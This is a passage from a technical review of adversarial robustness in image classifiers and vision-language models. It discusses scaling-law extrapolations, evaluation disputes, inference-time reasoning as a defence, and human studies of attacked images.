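Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful graphics processors available in 2024. That is about 700 million times the compute of their largest run, and it assumes unlimited perfect data. With the published constants, the formula gives 88.7% at 10^30 FLOPs, and the curve levels off just below the human score. The estimate is therefore better understood as the compute needed to come close to that plateau.

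The details of an extrapolation over nearly nine orders of magnitude deserve little trust, and the plateau depends heavily on the form of the equation. The main formula has a built-in loss floor, which is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76. The envelope fit has no floor, and at 10^25 FLOPs it predicts a loss of 0.50 for those images, already below the main formula's floor. The main formula itself predicts 0.61 at that budget, and the more elaborate one 0.63. These three losses convert to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. Bartoldson and colleagues regard the three methods as agreeing. The methods do agree fairly well on how to divide compute between network and data, but they differ on how much robustness very large compute budgets would give.

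Converting loss to robust accuracy adds uncertainty. TRADES loss combines clean and robust terms, so two networks with the same loss can have different robust accuracies. The linear relationship must also break down at some point, because it predicts accuracies above 100% for losses below 0.34. A loss of 0.48 is far below that of any network Bartoldson and colleagues trained, and a slight bend in the line before that point would move the plateau by several percentage points. The loss floor is also uncertain. The more elaborate formula puts it at 0.52 for perfect images, which lowers the plateau to about 87%.

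Part of the floor may come from the training recipe's label smoothing rather than from mistakes. Label smoothing trains a network to stay slightly below full confidence, so the network has some loss even when every answer is right.

All the runs used one family of convolutional networks on one small dataset, with the same attack and the same value of β. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest testing whether vision transformers on ImageNet follow the same pattern. Their near-term estimate, that another tenfold increase in compute should add 2 to 3 points, is better supported because it requires much less extrapolation. Under the power law that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted to different runs, a model at 73.7% would gain 1.7 points from the same increase.

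### Results above 73.71%

MeanSparse (Amini et al., 2024) takes Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network and adds operators that flatten small variations in its internal features around their means. The idea is that these variations contribute little to clean accuracy but carry much of an attack's effect. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rises to 75.28%, while clean accuracy falls from 93.68% to 93.60%.

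This gain involves no increase in scale, and it may not be real, because flattening a feature also disrupts the gradients that an attacker relies on. An attack that substitutes an approximate gradient for the new operators lowers the modified network's robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the original's 73.71%. RobustBench therefore ranks the original first, but Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack, ranks MeanSparse first.

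*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a network with random components and no adversarial training. It used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models that averages gradients over 20 random draws. The best earlier result under that test was 71.29%, and neither number is comparable with standard AutoAttack scores.

No larger training run has beaten the 2024 result on the leaderboard. This is weak evidence of a limit, because few people seem to have tried. When Bunzel surveyed RobustBench in July 2026, its newest model was still from 2024.

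### Extra compute at inference

Compute can also be used at inference, when a trained model answers a question. Zaremba and others found that language models resist many text attacks better when they reason for longer, but the benefit was much smaller for attacked images. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs altered to fool vision-language models, the longest reasoning lowered the attack success rate against a version of OpenAI's o1 only from 46% to 39%.

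*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) proposes that extra inference compute helps more when the contents of the attacked image resemble the model's training data. If so, adversarial training should make reasoning at inference time more useful. The paper compares three related vision-language models: LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training; FARE-LLaVA, whose image network received light adversarial fine-tuning; and Delta2-LLaVA, which comes from the same project as ΔCLIP and had adversarial training throughout.

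In one experiment, McDonald and colleagues asked a model for the shape of a football in a photograph while a PGD attacker altered the pixels to make the model answer "Cube". The prompt included a sentence saying that the ball was round and an instruction to trust the text if it conflicted with the image. They increased inference compute by repeating the sentence about the ball, and counted the steps the attacker needed. They ran similar tests on the shape, colour and texture of objects in four images.

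With a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, repeating a sentence five times raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE-LLaVA. At 16/255, FARE-LLaVA's average rose from 18.8 to 27.2, which fits the hypothesis, since a smaller perturbation leaves the image closer to the training data. However, repeating a sentence is a crude substitute for reasoning, and the attacks still succeeded after more steps.

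On Attack-Bard, McDonald and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before choosing among 30 labels.

| Model | Clean, without reasoning | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, without reasoning | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues emphasise that the gain on attacked images is statistically significant only for the two models with adversarial training. But the gains are 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points, and the differences between them are too small to be conclusive with 200 images. The attacks were designed against other models and had no effect on Delta2-LLaVA, so its 11-point gain is the usual benefit of reasoning.

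Inference compute seems to add to adversarial training without replacing it. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, which are far larger and have had no adversarial training, gained only 0.5 and 5 points on attacked images in a harder version of the test with 1,000 labels. InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, gained substantially from thousands of words of reasoning only after adversarial fine-tuning of its image network. Reasoning also did not reduce the loss in clean accuracy. Delta2-LLaVA trailed LLaVA-v1.5 on the unaltered photographs by 7.5 points without reasoning and by 9.5 points with it.

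## Whether more robust models see more as people do

Tsipras and colleagues reported that robust networks have gradients that look more meaningful to people, but their only evidence was example pictures from small models. Later studies tried to measure the effect, and a few offer evidence on whether it grows with robustness or model size.

### Perturbations without the photograph

Debenedetti and colleagues devised a test that needs no human viewers. They attacked their robust XCiT-S12 on 5,000 ImageNet images with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, then kept only the perturbations, rescaled to the full range of pixel values. If an attack hides a dog by altering its ears and muzzle, the perturbation should trace those features, and a good classifier might still recognise a dog in it. They ran three large standard classifiers on the perturbations and counted how often the original class was among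 the top five answers.

| Network attacked | ConvNeXt-XL | BeiT-L | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, robust | 43.86% | 49.52% | 40.24% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 38.40% | 45.02% | 36.70% |
| XCiT-S12, standard | 0.84% | 0.78% | 0.84% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.82% | 0.74% | 0.80% |

Five random guesses among a thousand classes would include the right one 0.5% of the time, so perturbations for standard networks carry almost no trace of the object. The test uses other networks in place of people, and it measures whether a perturbation depicts the object under attack, not whether the attacked photograph looks like something else. The two robust networks are about the same size, so the difference in their scores is no evidence about size. The XCiT, trained with the light recipe, is the more robust of the two, and its higher scores may reflect its robustness or its architecture.

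### People and the images that fooled the best network

Bartoldson and colleagues compared their largest network's errors with human judgments. Under AutoAttack, the network classified 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and misclassified the other 2,629. Three members of the research team sorted the attacked versions of those 2,629 images into the ten classes and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high, then did the same with the clean versions. GPT-4, at that time one of the strongest models that could interpret images, also classified the attacked versions.

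GPT-4 gave the original label for 1,160 images, or 44.12%. The three people averaged about 1,675, or 64%. To turn this into a score for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also recognise all 7,371 images that the network got right:

human accuracy = (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%. The human figure is close to the plateau near 90% that the scaling law predicts for perfect training images. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that both figures are limited by "invalid" images, which are attacked images that no longer show the object in their label.

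Their rule counts an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. A single hesitant answer is not enough, because people who were unsure often guessed correctly. Under this rule, 1,902 images are valid and 727 are not. Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273 and changes the scores as follows.

| | All images | Valid images only |
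|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Gap (points) | 16.75 | 16.97 |

The network's score and the human score both rise by about six points, so the gap between them stays at 17 points. Invalid images help explain why people score below 100%, but they explain almost none of this gap.

In 39% of the invalid images, about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, and they make up about 11% of the network's errors. In one, an attacked horse looks like a dog. The rest of the invalid images are ambiguous, with no clear object, and one participant remarked that the attack seemed to blur parts of the object into the background. Deceptive images are better evidence of shared perception, because an attack could make an image unreadable without using anything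 that people and the network have in common.

The attacks used in training may cause the same problem. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker, ten-step training attack to the horse image, the result looked like a cross between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still require the network to classify it as a horse.

### How firm the human figure is

The viewers were three colleagues who knew the dataset and knew that someone had tampered with the pictures, so they are a very small and unusual sample. Because one confident correct answer makes an image valid, a larger panel using the same rule would reject fewer images.

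Some of the human errors are not caused by the attack. The images are tiny, and the network misclassified 632 of the 2,629 without any perturbation. People were 25% less accurate on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, so their clean accuracy was 85% to 89%, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. If we extend this to the whole test set as before, people score 96% or 97% on clean images. The attack then lowers their accuracy by about six points, and the remaining three or four points of error come from images that were already hard to classify.

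The assumption about the other 7,371 images raises the human estimate. If people missed only 2% of them, it would fall by 1.5 points.

The attack was also designed against the network, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, the human score does not measure how people would do if someone could attack their vision directly, and GPT-4's score does not make it a robust model. This weakens the match between the human score and the plateau predicted by the scaling law, which is for a network facing attacks designed against itself. People saw images designed to fool one particular network, and attacking a more robust network would produce different images. Bartoldson and colleagues did not repeat the study with a weaker network, so it cannot show whether invalid images become more common as models improve.

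They published part of the image set as an online quiz, but no larger replication seems to have followed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives two more examples from CIFAR-100, a house that became a road and a sea that became a mountain, and reports that people saw the same change as the model. Both attacks stayed within 8/255. People can notice perturbations of that size, although researchers often assume they are invisible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people asked to spot perturbed images succeeded more than 80% of the time at 8/255, though noticing a perturbation is much easier than being misled by it.

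### Misleading people on ImageNet

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a larger experiment with sharper pictures. It used four ResNet-50s, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The budget limits the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. Each network guided perturbations of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "crab". The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of the nine classes.

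Perturbations generated from the standard network had almost no effect on people. With the network trained at a budget of 3, perturbations of size 30 led people to abandon the original class about 90% of the time. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

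These perturbations are much larger than the ones used to test robustness on ImageNet, where a change of 4/255 in every pixel value has an ℓ2 norm of 6.1. In the targeted experiment, people chose the intended class in more than 10% of trials only once the budget reached about 9. Invalid images may therefore be rarer on ImageNet at 4/255 than on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. However, the thousand narrow classes of the full ImageNet dataset, many of them dog breeds, are easier to confuse than nine broad ones.

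More robust training did not always bring the networks closer to people. Perturbations made with the network trained at a budget of 1 disrupted people's answers less than those made with the network trained at 3, but those made with the network trained at 10 were also less effective for a given perturbation size. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained under the ℓ∞ norm, which all the scaling studies use, gave significantly weaker control over people's answers. Even with the best network, disrupting people's answers took about twice the perturbation needed to cause the same disruption in a second robust network of the same type. All four networks were the same size and differed in the strength of the training attack.

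### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with random noise, whereas the experiments above all start from photographs. They then change the pixels step by step to raise the probability of the class until it passes 0.9.

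They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the others, d equals k. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so d can be at most 3,072. For real photographs of one class, d is about 10, compared with about 3,060 for a standard WideResNet-28-10. The images this network confidently classifies as cats therefore vary in almost every possible direction, and nearly all of them look like noise.

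Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial perturbations exist. If the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, some part of it lies close to any picture of a dog. In their toy model, where each set is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises from very low to the maximum.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust, which is still 25 times the ratio for photographs. Only a few classes produced recognisable samples. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 to 3,016 and produced nothing recognisable. A network with 60% robust accuracy produced recognisable dogs and horses, with ratios around 300, and one with 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer,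 with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

The trend was the same on ImageNet, where more robust networks had lower ratios. A standard ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Large-scale training without attacks does not seem to lower the ratio. OpenAI's CLIP had a ratio above 135,000, and it was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

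The 18 networks differ in architecture, loss function, training data and size, so this correlation cannot show that scale itself shrinks the manifold. The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 also complicates the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about CIFAR-10 photographs that they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%. The threshold therefore selects images that a robust network classifies with more confidence than most real ones, and part of the fall in dimension may come from robust networks' lower confidence in general. For the horse class of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, the search failed to reach the threshold.

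The starting point also matters. The search starts from random noise, which has a participation ratio of about 3,072, and stops at the first image that passes, so the standard network's 3,060 mostly reflects how little the noise had to change. Gaziv and colleagues also started from noise in one experiment, but they used the full budget of 30 instead of stopping early. People picked the intended class 70% of the time, though they had only nine answers to choose from, and Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures for some classes were often unconvincing.

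The two studies of CIFAR-10 are compatible, because one examines images within 8/255 of a photograph and the other examines images produced by starting from noise. Even near photographs, a robust network's mistakes only sometimes coincide with changes that people also see. Of the best network's 2,629 errors, 727 (28%) were on invalid images. The other 1,902 were on images in which people, or one person and GPT-4, could still identify the object.

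### Does agreement with people grow with size?

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* comes closest to directly testing whether more robust models see more as people do. It used an image generator to search for pictures to which two robust ImageNet networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, and each picture received ten answers.

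The four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made using them, which is no better than chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The networks' agreement stayed at chance even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer. The design did not force this result, because when simulated human answers followed one network's predictions, that network agreed with them at least 85% of the time.

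Pictures chosen to expose a network's weaknesses make that network look bad, so the fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in creating the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks ranged from 23 million to 198 million parameters and included all three XCiTs. Their agreement with people had no significant correlation with size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy. However, a modest trend could easily be missed among 17 networks with different training recipes, and none came near AdvXL's billion parameters. The comparison also included no standard networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training had already brought these models closer to people.

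Other measures of likeness to human vision give mixed results. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), CLIP and DINO models predicted people's judgements of image similarity better after adversarial fine-tuning. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine robust ImageNet networks matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques slightly less well than standard networks did. The robust networks closely resembled one another, which suggests that adversarial training leads to a common solution that differs from the biological one. A broad survey of vision models, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), found only a weak average correlation between robustness and likeness to human vision, though a few benchmarks predicted robustness well.

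Increasing model size alone may reduce perceptual alignment. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared standard transformers with people's ratings of distorted images and found that larger models matched the ratings less well, regardless of training set size. Heavier augmentation also reduced the match. There seems to be no comparable series of adversarially trained transformers, so it is unclear whether robust training would reverse the trend.
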